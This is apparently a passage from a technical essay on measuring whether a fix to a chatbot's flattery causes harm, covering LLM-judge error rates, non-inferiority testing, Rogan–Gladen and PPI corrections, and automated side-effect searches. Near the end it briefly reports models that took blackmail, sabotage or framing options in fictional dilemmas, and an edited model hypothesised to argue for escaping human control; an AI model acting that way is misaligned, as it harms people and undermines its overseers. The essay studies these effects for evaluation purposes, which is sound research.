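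Newer judges show a similar pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a very different kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. On chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, the judges agreed with each other (0.66 on average) more than with the human labels (0.31), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Larger models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

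Mistakes in the human labels would inflate these figures, because two judges that are both right will appear to share an error whenever the label is wrong. The judges also tended to give lower scores than people, perhaps because the human raters had different instructions. If that difference were uniform, it would cancel out when π₀ and π₁ are compared. The results are therefore better evidence that current judges resemble each other than that they are all wrong.

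Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

In tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when researchers read each model's judgement from its internal activations. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, that reduction lowers their shared error, the proportion of false claims that both accept, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Fully independent judges would share only 4%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one judge with one that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers the shared error to 6.3%. The measured benefit of mixing families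 was even smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of reading the activations showed a slight increase. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They gave each model two claims that can't both be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. A developer could do the same by asking two judges, in separate requests, whether π₁'s answer is more truthful than π₀'s and whether it is less truthful. But if both judges consistently prefer the less truthful answer, they won't contradict themselves, and the test will miss the error.

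## How label errors distort a before-and-after comparison

People can catch errors that two AI judges share. If they label a few hundred of the chatbot's answers, the developer can count how often the judge passes a good answer and how often it passes a bad one. These rates determine how much the judge distorts the comparison between π₀, the flattering chatbot, and π₁, the version after the fix.

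The arithmetic is simplest when the judge gives each answer a pass or a fail, for example on whether it is helpful. Let θ be the share of answers that really are helpful. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of helpful answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of unhelpful answers that it fails. (These subscripts stand for good and bad answers, not for the two versions of the chatbot.) The judge also passes some unhelpful answers by mistake, so the pass rate that the developer sees is

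p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are helpful, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70. The judge passes 42 of the 60 helpful answers and 12 of the 40 unhelpful ones, so the observed pass rate is 54%. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same formula applies to win rates, with θ as the share of prompts on which people prefer π₁.

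### Equal error rates shrink the change

The formula can also be written as p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the term 1 − q₀ cancels out when the developer subtracts one pass rate from the other:

change in p = J × change in θ

With both rates at 0.70, J is 0.40. If the fix lowers the share of helpful answers from 60% to 50%, the observed pass rate falls only from 54% to 50%, so a 10-point drop looks like a 4-point one. The same problem occurs in drug trials. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that misclassifying patients equally often in both groups makes a treatment's effect look smaller than it is.

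Rates of 0.70 are realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the human preference in 68.34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. If its errors were equally common in both directions, its J would be about 0.37. GPT-5.2 may be a better judge than this suggests, because a single user's vote is a noisy label, but a developer who uses such votes as ground truth will see the lower figure.

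A smaller observed change takes many more prompts to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding the 10-point harm at the 5% significance level, a developer with a perfect judge needs about 385 answers from each version. With a judge whose J is 0.40, the developer needs about 2,450, more than six times as many, because the required sample grows roughly with 1/J². With that judge and the 1,000 held-out prompts in the flattery example, the developer would miss the harm 57% of the time.

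These figures treat the two sets of answers as separate samples. Testing both versions on the same prompts normally reduces the number of prompts needed, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both. If the true verdicts on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, a perfect judge needs only half as many prompts. But if the noisy judge errs independently on the two answers, its verdicts lose most of that correlation, and it needs only about 8% fewer prompts. The noisy judge then needs nearly 12 times as many prompts as the perfect one. In practice, the judge will often make the same error on two similar answers, which makes the difference smaller.

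### Why "no significant harm" proves little

A developer who finds no significant drop in helpfulness may report that the fix did no harm. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call this one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A non-significant result can mean there is no real difference, or that the sample was too small or noisy to show one. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 found that 67% claimed two treatments were equivalent because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

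Judge errors make the misreading worse, because an inaccurate judge is less likely to detect a significant drop. So a developer who wants the fix to pass has no incentive to improve the judge.

### Setting a tolerance for harm

Drug regulators deal with this by requiring evidence that any loss is acceptably small. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that researchers are willing to accept. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the new treatment and the old one, and the new treatment passes only if the interval excludes losses as large as the margin. In the flattery example, if the margin is five points, an interval from −4 to +2 passes and an interval from −9 to +3 fails. Neither shows a significant drop, but the second includes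 a possible loss of nine points.

The guideline strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after seeing the results. It also rejects using an expected advantage in some other respect to justify a wider margin at the planning stage. By the same reasoning, developers shouldn't set a margin that allows a larger loss of helpfulness just because they expect π₁ to flatter less. They can weigh the loss of helpfulness against the reduction in flattery once they have measured both.

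A non-inferiority test still needs a good judge. The guideline warns that when a trial is poor at detecting differences, treatments look more alike, which raises the risk of wrongly declaring the new one no worse. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives the example of a researcher who favours the new treatment and reports similar outcomes for everyone, which is possible even without knowing who received which treatment. A judge with a low J has much the same effect without favouring anyone. With 1,000 prompts and a five-point margin, a judge that tossed a coin would pass π₁ about 61% of the time, however much worse π₁ had become. A perfect judge would pass a harmless fix about 63% of the time.

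The developer therefore has to shrink the margin by the same factor as the change. With a J of 0.40, a true loss of five points appears as two, so the observed interval must lie above −2. If the developer leaves the margin at five, the test allows a true loss of up to 12.5 points. A fix that did 10 points of harm would then pass only 6% or 7% of the time with 1,000 prompts, but 95% of the time with all 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts. With the correct two-point margin, a harmless fix needs about 9,700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 1,500 when the judge is perfect.

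To shrink the margin correctly, the developer needs to know J, and that takes a calibration set, a sample of answers labelled by people as well as by the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for the uncertainty in such a sample. They deal with the failure rate of one model instead of a change between two. If α is the highest acceptable failure rate, the matching limit on the judge's verdicts is

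α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

TPR is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 25% of π₁'s answers are unhelpful, using a judge with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30. The judge would flag 40% of answers if exactly 25% were unhelpful, so 40% is the limit on flagged answers. Feng and colleagues lower this limit to allow for chance in the estimates of TPR and FPR. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, 25 of them on unhelpful answers, their formula lowers it to about 32%. To meet that limit on average, π₁ could have only about 6% unhelpful answers. The 100 human labels alone could support the same conclusion if people found up to 17 unhelpful answers among them. Feng and colleagues likewise find that adding a judge improves the test only when the judge is good enough.

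### Unequal error rates can reverse the sign

So far, the judge's error rates have been the same before and after the fix. They may differ because of self-preference, shared lineage or a taste for some style that the fix adds or removes. In the following example, the judge becomes more lenient towards unhelpful answers:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really helpful (θ) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
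| Sensitivity (q₁) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity (q₀) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Observed pass rate (p) | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Helpfulness falls by five points, but the observed pass rate rises by four. This could happen if π₁'s comments became vague and the judge accepted them as helpful. The observed change has three parts:

change in p = J × change in θ + θ × change in q₁ − (1 − θ) × change in q₀

J is the value before the fix, and the θ in the last two terms is the value after it. The real loss lowers the observed pass rate by 2.75 points (0.55 × 5), and the fall in specificity raises it by 6.75 (0.45 × 15), for a net gain of 4. A fall in specificity of only about 6 points, from 0.70 to 0.64, would have hidden the loss by keeping the observed pass rate the same.

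A non-inferiority test doesn't help here. With 1,000 prompts, the interval for the observed change runs from about −0.2 to +8.2, so π₁ passes easily. With 10,000 prompts, the false improvement would be highly statistically significant.

Label errors can also make a harmless fix look harmful. Suppose helpfulness stays at 0.60 but the judge rates frank answers too low, so its sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The observed pass rate drops from 63% to 57%, and the fix appears to have reduced helpfulness by six points.

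A developer can also create unequal error rates accidentally by scoring π₀ with one version of the judge and π₁ with the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how updates changed models' scores for student essays. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 shifted the average score by 133 points, about two-thirds of a step on each of the rubric's five parts. Replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite shifted it by 125 points in the opposite direction. The shifts followed no consistent pattern, even within one company's models, so a developer can't apply a standard correction.

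The average score can also miss important changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models on machine learning research proposals. For Mistral-Small, 93% of the scores had the same value, so the average was not very informative, but the update changed 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30%. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on reference items before relying on it, which takes about 200 judge calls. For a behavioural fix, it is simpler to keep π₀'s answers and have one version of the judge score both sets. The developer should do this promptly, because the provider in *LLM Judges as Raters* restricted access to one of the judges during the study.

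### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the formula for p can be solved for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Suppose that people label 400 answers by each version of the chatbot, and that the counts exactly match the error rates in the last example:

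| Version | Helpful answers the judge passed | Unhelpful answers the judge passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 204 of 240 | 48 of 160 | 252 of 400 |
| π₁ | 187 of 220 | 81 of 180 | 268 of 400 |

For π₁, sensitivity is 187/220, or 0.85, and specificity is 99/180, or 0.55. The judge passed 67% of π₁'s answers to the 1,000 test prompts, so the corrected rate is (0.67 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.40, or 0.55. The corrected rate for π₀ is (0.63 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55, or 0.60, so the correction recovers the five-point loss from π₀ to π₁.

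Suppose the developer has human labels only for π₀ and uses the error rates measured on π₀ for both versions. The corrected rate for π₁ becomes (0.67 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55, or 0.67, and helpfulness appears to have risen by 7.3 points, which is further from the truth than the four-point rise in the raw verdicts. When both versions share one set of error rates, the correction divides the observed change by J, so it magnifies false changes as well as real ones.

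The division by J also magnifies chance errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of judged answers and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unhelpful and helpful answers in the calibration set. Judging more answers reduces only the first term, so the remaining uncertainty depends on how many answers people have labelled. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected pass rate in that example is zero and the interval can't extend below it, which makes it unusually narrow. With the same judge and a true pass rate of 60%, the developer would need about 560 labels on each version, split evenly between helpful and unhelpful answers.

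Lee, Zeng and colleagues also compared the correction with using human labels alone. Even with unlimited AI labels, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 0.85 for the correction to give a more precise estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to do better than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The corrected intervals for six chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, so a five-point side effect would usually go undetected.

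### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average, then subtracts the difference, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau et al., 2024) was an early application of PPI to comparisons between AI models. In the calibration set above, the judge passed 268 of π₁'s 400 answers and people passed 220, so the judge's pass rate was 12 percentage points too high. Subtracting 12 from the 67% on the test prompts gives 55%. For π₀, the judge's pass rate was 3 points too high, so 63% becomes 60%.

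PPI also works for scores from 1 to 5, such as UltraFeedback's, because it needs only the average difference between the judge's scores and people's. The Rogan–Gladen correction would require estimating how often the judge gives each score to answers with each human score, and some of those 25 combinations would be too rare to estimate well.

A weak judge can make PPI less precise than human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

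estimate = human average in the calibration set + λ × (judge's average in the test set − judge's average in the calibration set)

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For a judge with a J near 0, that λ is close to 0.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain why this works well in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The best way to use a verdict is to replace it with the probability that the answer is helpful given that verdict. In π₁'s calibration set, 187 of the 268 answers that the judge passed were helpful (70%), as were 33 of the 132 that it failed (25%). A pass should therefore count as 0.70 and a fail as 0.25. The average over the test prompts is then 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.25, or 0.55. They show that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, PPI++ with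 the best λ is as precise as this method. They also prove that ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The table applies these papers' variance formulas to the sign-reversal example, with 1,000 judged answers and 400 human-labelled ones from each version. The true change is −5 points.

| Method | Expected estimate (points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | +4.0 | ±4.2 |
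| Human labels alone | −5.0 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with π₀'s error rates for both | +7.3 | ±7.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −5.0 | ±15.6 |
| PPI, separate calibration | −5.0 | ±8.0 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −5.0 | ±6.2 |

The raw verdicts have the smallest margin of error but point in the wrong direction. PPI++ is the most precise of the methods that are right on average, but it barely improves on human labels alone because the judge is weak. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.90 for both versions, the PPI++ margin would fall to about ±5.1. Even then, 400 labels on each version would not reliably detect a five-point loss.

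Lee, Zeng and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can handle a calibration set whose share of good answers differs from the test set's. Suppose the developer calibrates on unusually hard prompts, where only 30% of π₁'s answers are helpful, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge would pass 57% of those answers, which is 27 points too many. Ordinary PPI would subtract those 27 points from π₁'s pass rate on the test prompts and give 40%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 55%. This matters when a developer has to reuse old labels. Someone checking a new fix can avoid the problem by choosing the prompts for human labelling at random from the test prompts, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

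### When correction made a comparison worse

Fiedler tested these methods on real verdicts. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. The exam's answer key supplied the true labels, and Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. One version of the Rogan–Gladen correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, as if Qwen were an existing model with human labels and Gemma a new one without any. A developer who has labelled only π₀'s answers is in the same position.

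On the biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
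| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| PPI++, separate calibration, twice the labels | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so its raw verdicts favoured Qwen even though Gemma was better. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen more than doubled the mistake. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval so wide that it ruled out almost nothing. Only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead by about ten points.

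An unlucky calibration sample probably explains much of that overshoot. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma, so PPI++ relied almost entirely on the answer key for that model. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar PPI++ estimates of +0.137 and +0.133 from the same calibration questions. If the sample caused the overshoot, more labelled questions would have helped, but a more sophisticated correction would not.

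Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. That difference clearly warned of a problem in biology, but not in maths. The models were almost equally accurate in maths, with a true difference of +0.003, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still gave an estimate of −0.089 for Mistral Large, with an interval that excluded zero. A non-significant difference in J therefore doesn't show that two models can share error rates, just as finding no significant harm doesn't show that there was no harm.

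The raw verdicts did better on some other subjects. Gemma 4 31B's verdicts gave the true difference of +0.012 in engineering, and Mistral Large's were off by only 0.001 in law. But in both subjects the judges had misjudged each model's accuracy, and the errors happened to cancel out, which a developer couldn't have known without the answer key.

Fiedler compared models from two companies, Gemma and Qwen. π₀ and π₁ are versions of one chatbot that share most of their training and give similar answers to many prompts, so a judge's error rates should usually be closer for them. The size of Fiedler's errors is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should expect. But the differences that matter when checking a fix are also small. In the sign-reversal example, a six-point change in specificity was enough to hide a five-point loss.

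### Collecting human labels on both versions

A developer can't safely assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, and showing they are close enough would take a very large sample. With 400 human labels on each version, the margin of error for the difference in specificity is about ±10 points, too wide to rule out the six-point change. It is safer to collect human labels on both versions and correct each version's results separately. Labels on UltraFeedback's stored answers are no substitute, because 17 other models wrote those answers.

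Statistics can't fully replace the labels either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone contain no information about how much of its preference reflects quality and how much reflects bias. If a judge favours longer answers, for example, the longer ones may be better. A few trusted labels can test this, as can comparing the same content in two formats. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proposes a partial solution for new models without human labels. It uses human and AI verdicts on older models to learn how a judge's preferences differ from people's depending on features such as length and formatting. But if π₁ is frank in a way that none of the older models were, their data won't show how the judge treats that frankness.

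The developer needs fewer labels if people assess both versions' answers to the same prompts. Suppose the fix has no overall effect on helpfulness, and people give the two versions different verdicts on 15% of prompts. With about 470 prompts, or 940 labels, the fix would have an 80% chance of passing a test with a five-point margin. The developer would need about 3,000 labels for the same chance if each version answered different prompts. At the $0.67 per label that Lee, Kim and colleagues cite, 940 labels would cost about $630, although people who know something about fiction would probably charge more.

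PPI++ can use these paired labels directly. For each prompt, the developer subtracts π₀'s verdict from π₁'s, giving −1, 0 or +1, separately for the human and judge verdicts. The estimate is the average human difference, adjusted using the judge's differences on the prompts that people didn't label. To calculate the margin of error, Fiedler resamples the questions at random many times, keeping both models' results for each question together to preserve the benefit of pairing.

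The developer should choose the prompts at random, but may want extra labels on rare cases, such as requests for an opinion on a story. If so, the overall average should weight those cases by their share of the test set. The raters shouldn't know which version wrote an answer. They also need the same definition of helpfulness as the judge, or a difference in instructions will look like judge error.

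All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. If individual raters match a careful majority 80% of the time in both directions, their J is 0.60, and a real loss of five points will look like three. Having three people label each answer reduces this problem but triples the cost. Extra raters won't help if they like flattery, because the correction will then move the judge towards the wrong standard.

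Once both versions have human labels, the developer can decide how much to rely on the judge. If J is high for both, AI verdicts on thousands more prompts can narrow the margin of error considerably. If J is low for either version, PPI++ will give the judge little weight, and the developer would do better to spend the remaining budget on more human labels. In that case, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction with the most favourable result.

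## What other evidence a check of a fix needs

Human labels can correct a judge's verdict on a question the developer thought to ask, such as whether π₁ is less helpful than π₀. They don't reveal changes nobody asked about, and raters can miss factual errors just as models do. A developer therefore also needs evidence that depends neither on anyone's opinion of an answer nor on a list of qualities written in advance.

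### Tests with an answer key

An answer key can expose errors that every available judge shares, because no model decides what counts as correct. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used an answer key to test a fix for flattery in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. Their reward favours answers that are more common among the model's own samples than the model predicted in those samples, so training needed no labeller. They asked the model 100 true-or-false questions twice, with and without a statement of the user's opinion. After training, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

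The accuracy figure matters because a model can stop changing its answers by always giving the same one. If it always replied "true", it would score only about 50% on this balanced test. Two of the paper's training runs collapsed in a similar way.

The study is weaker evidence that the fix did no harm. All 166 of its significance tests were one-sided, for improvement only, so even a large drop in accuracy would not have counted as significant. A test of 100 questions would also miss small losses, because at 90% accuracy chance alone can move the difference between two versions by about eight points. True-or-false questions also don't measure whether the model still writes useful comments on a short story.

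### A second judge and well-placed human comparisons

A judge of separate lineage can expose self-preference and preference leakage. If a GPT-4 judge rates π₁ as more helpful and an apparently unrelated judge rates it as less helpful, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer can ask people about the prompts where the judges disagree. Agreement between the judges is less informative because unrelated models share many errors. These shared errors also limit panels of judges.

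Human raters should spend most of their time on prompts where the two versions give different answers. If π₀ and π₁ answer a question about vitamin D in almost the same words, a rater can only record a tie. Suppose the answers differ in substance on 250 of the 1,000 held-out prompts. Raters compare those 250 pairs and prefer π₁ in 100, π₀ in 125 and neither in 25. If the other 750 prompts count as ties, the net change is (100 − 125)/1,000, or −2.5 points, with a margin of error of about ±2.9 points. If the raters had instead compared answers to 250 prompts chosen at random, only about 62 of the pairs would have differed in substance, and the margin would have been about ±5.9 points.

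The developer shouldn't let the AI judge choose the 250 prompts, because it would leave out any prompt where it overlooks a difference. Comparing the texts directly is safer, and people should also read a sample of the remaining pairs. If they read 100 of those and find no real differences, the share of remaining pairs that have one is probably below 3%.

### Searching for changes that nobody listed

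A developer who scores only helpfulness and truthfulness may not notice that π₁ has started to bring up politics. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search for such changes without specifying them in advance.

The search begins by giving the original and altered models the same prompts, with the same settings. Pope and colleagues used prompts from Persona, BOLD and TruthfulQA. In Persona, the model has to indicate whether it would make statements such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness", and in BOLD it has to finish sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers sorted the prompts into 200 groups by topic, so that each comparison covers similar prompts.

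For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ, in about 100 words at most. The description is only a hypothesis. GPT-5 may have noticed an accident of those 40 answers, so a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, tests it on prompts that GPT-5 hasn't seen. Qwen receives the description and a single answer, without being told which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. It does this for 120 to 400 answers per hypothesis, half from each model. The measure of success is

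AUC = P(original's answer scores higher) + ½ × P(equal scores)

for one answer drawn at random from each model. An AUC of 0.5 means that the description is no help in telling the models apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

With many hypotheses, some will pass by luck. If all 135 hypotheses from the Persona prompts were worthless, about seven would still pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the M hypotheses from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one for which

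p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) × 0.05

where i is its rank. That hypothesis and all those ranked above it count as confirmed. On average, no more than about 5% of confirmed hypotheses should then be flukes. A single real difference among 135 needs a p-value below 0.00037, but if 40 hypotheses pass, the fortieth needs only 0.015.

### Planted personas and three real interventions

To test whether the search finds known changes, the researchers told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. They tested 36 personas four times each, searching with prompts about the other 35 topics. In every run, at least one confirmed hypothesis identified the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced such a hypothesis.

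Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a hypothesis matched the persona. Two of the researchers checked 60 of its judgements and agreed with it on 83% and 77% of them, and with each other on 77%. Requiring only one match among 35 topics is a lenient standard, and a planted persona is a much less subtle change than a typical behavioural fix. Some personas were also hard to find. Only 10% of topics revealed the one opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended not to adopt it.

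The researchers then searched for the effects of three real interventions. The first trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, the second edited ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, and the third trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of confirmed hypotheses over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
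|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The edited model is the best argument for an open-ended search. Its scores on the standard Persona test, which measures only how likely the model is to answer yes or no, moved by about 1.5 percentage points on average. But when it wrote freely about entertainers, it often described them as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.877 on its own group of prompts. One of the ten edits had changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the topic seems to have spread to unrelated answers.

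Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model became more willing to justify harm and deception, but the evidence for this is much weaker. For example, the hypothesis that it argued more often for escaping human control had an AUC of 0.584 on its own prompts and 0.492 on others, which is no better than guessing. The hypotheses also combine several differences, so Qwen can identify the model from one part of a description even when another part is wrong. GPT-5's final summary of themes has no statistical test.

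The Harry Potter case shows how much a search's findings depend on its prompts. On BOLD's prompts about people and institutions, the search found that the altered model left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors. None of the hypotheses from BOLD mentioned Harry Potter, so the search missed the change the intervention was meant to make.

### How far the search depends on model judges

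The search still relies on model judgement, because models propose, test and summarise the differences. Its main protection is that Qwen has to identify which model wrote an answer, rather than decide which answer is better, and the researchers know which model wrote each one because they generated the text themselves. A judge that favours flattery might mark a frank answer as unhelpful, but that preference can't make two identical models distinguishable. Qwen's errors will mostly make the search miss real differences.

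The list of side effects changed when another model replaced Qwen as the judge. For the edited model, Qwen confirmed an average of 29.3 hypotheses per collection of prompts, while GPT-5-nano confirmed 16.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite confirmed 14.0. All three judges still ranked the interventions in the same order by size of effect. GPT-5 proposed all the hypotheses in these tests, so the blind test could not cover any difference that GPT-5 missed.

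People still have to decide whether a confirmed difference is harmful, harmless or welcome. The search covers only single replies, which the researchers cut off at 112 tokens (roughly 80 words), and it looks for typical behaviour rather than rare failures. It costs only about nine cents per hypothesis, or $18 for all 200.

Measurements inside the model can help a developer choose prompts for the search. Sharma and colleagues found that side effects tended to be larger when two behaviours shared more of their internal representation. But some pairs with little overlap also had strong effects, so low overlap is not a good reason to leave a behaviour out of the search.

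### How published fixes tested for harm

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to avoid side effects by training only the neurons that best predicted sycophancy, about 3% of those in certain layers of Gemma 2. Gemini wrote flattering and neutral answers for the training data, and a model the paper doesn't name checked that each answer was flattering or neutral as intended. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer, before and after training.

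| Subject | Gemma 2 2B, before | After | Gemma 2 9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

The paper's text says that sycophancy fell on all three sets, but it rose sharply on politics in both models. The smaller model's improvements are hard to interpret because random answers would also score 50%. The model may have stopped deferring to users, or it may have lost some of its ability to tell the answers apart. A test of general ability would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none. Training few neurons gives reason to hope for few side effects, but they still need to be measured.

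Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, checked for harm much more thoroughly when they trained Gemma 3 12B to make up fewer facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, marked false claims in Gemma's answers and graded Gemma's attempts to correct them. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activations, to predict these grades, and used the predictions as the reward. The complete system flags doubtful claims as Gemma writes and prompts it to correct or withdraw them. This system reduced false claims by 58%, while the trained model on its own reduced them by only 10%.

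A model can make fewer false claims by making fewer claims, so the researchers counted total claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini also preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 999 comparisons, with a margin of error of about three points. But Gemini had supplied the labels that shaped the fix, and it also counted the false claims that remained. Prasad and colleagues partly addressed this circularity by checking more than 500 examples by hand, though they don't report the error rate.

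The preference test also left out the corrections, which account for most of the 58%. The detailed results show that the monitor wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model left such claims unchanged 29% to 44% of the time when it had one attempt at a correction, while the trained model almost never did. The 58% already accounts for these mistaken corrections, so the system still helped overall, but a user would sometimes see it take back a correct statement.

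Ten standard benchmarks provided evidence that did not come from Gemini. Nine scores moved by a point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably not sampling noise, though it could reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. The benchmark software gave the original model 23.3% on a maths benchmark where Google reports 83.8%, which suggests that the software often marked correct answers as wrong.

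The table sets the roles in these two fixes beside those in the true-or-false study.

| Fix | Writer of training answers | Labeller | Judge of the result | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Gemini | Unnamed model | Sycophancy tests | None reported |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, imitated by probes | Gemini 2.5 Pro and standard benchmarks | More than 500 spot checks |
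| Mytsyk and colleagues | The model being trained | None | Answer key | Authors checked the questions |

### When a fix learns the test

A fix can also pass because its training resembled the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude, acting on its own, could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, used a model to filter out transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved, and trained on about 10,000 of the rest. The rate fell only to 15%. Training on answers that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

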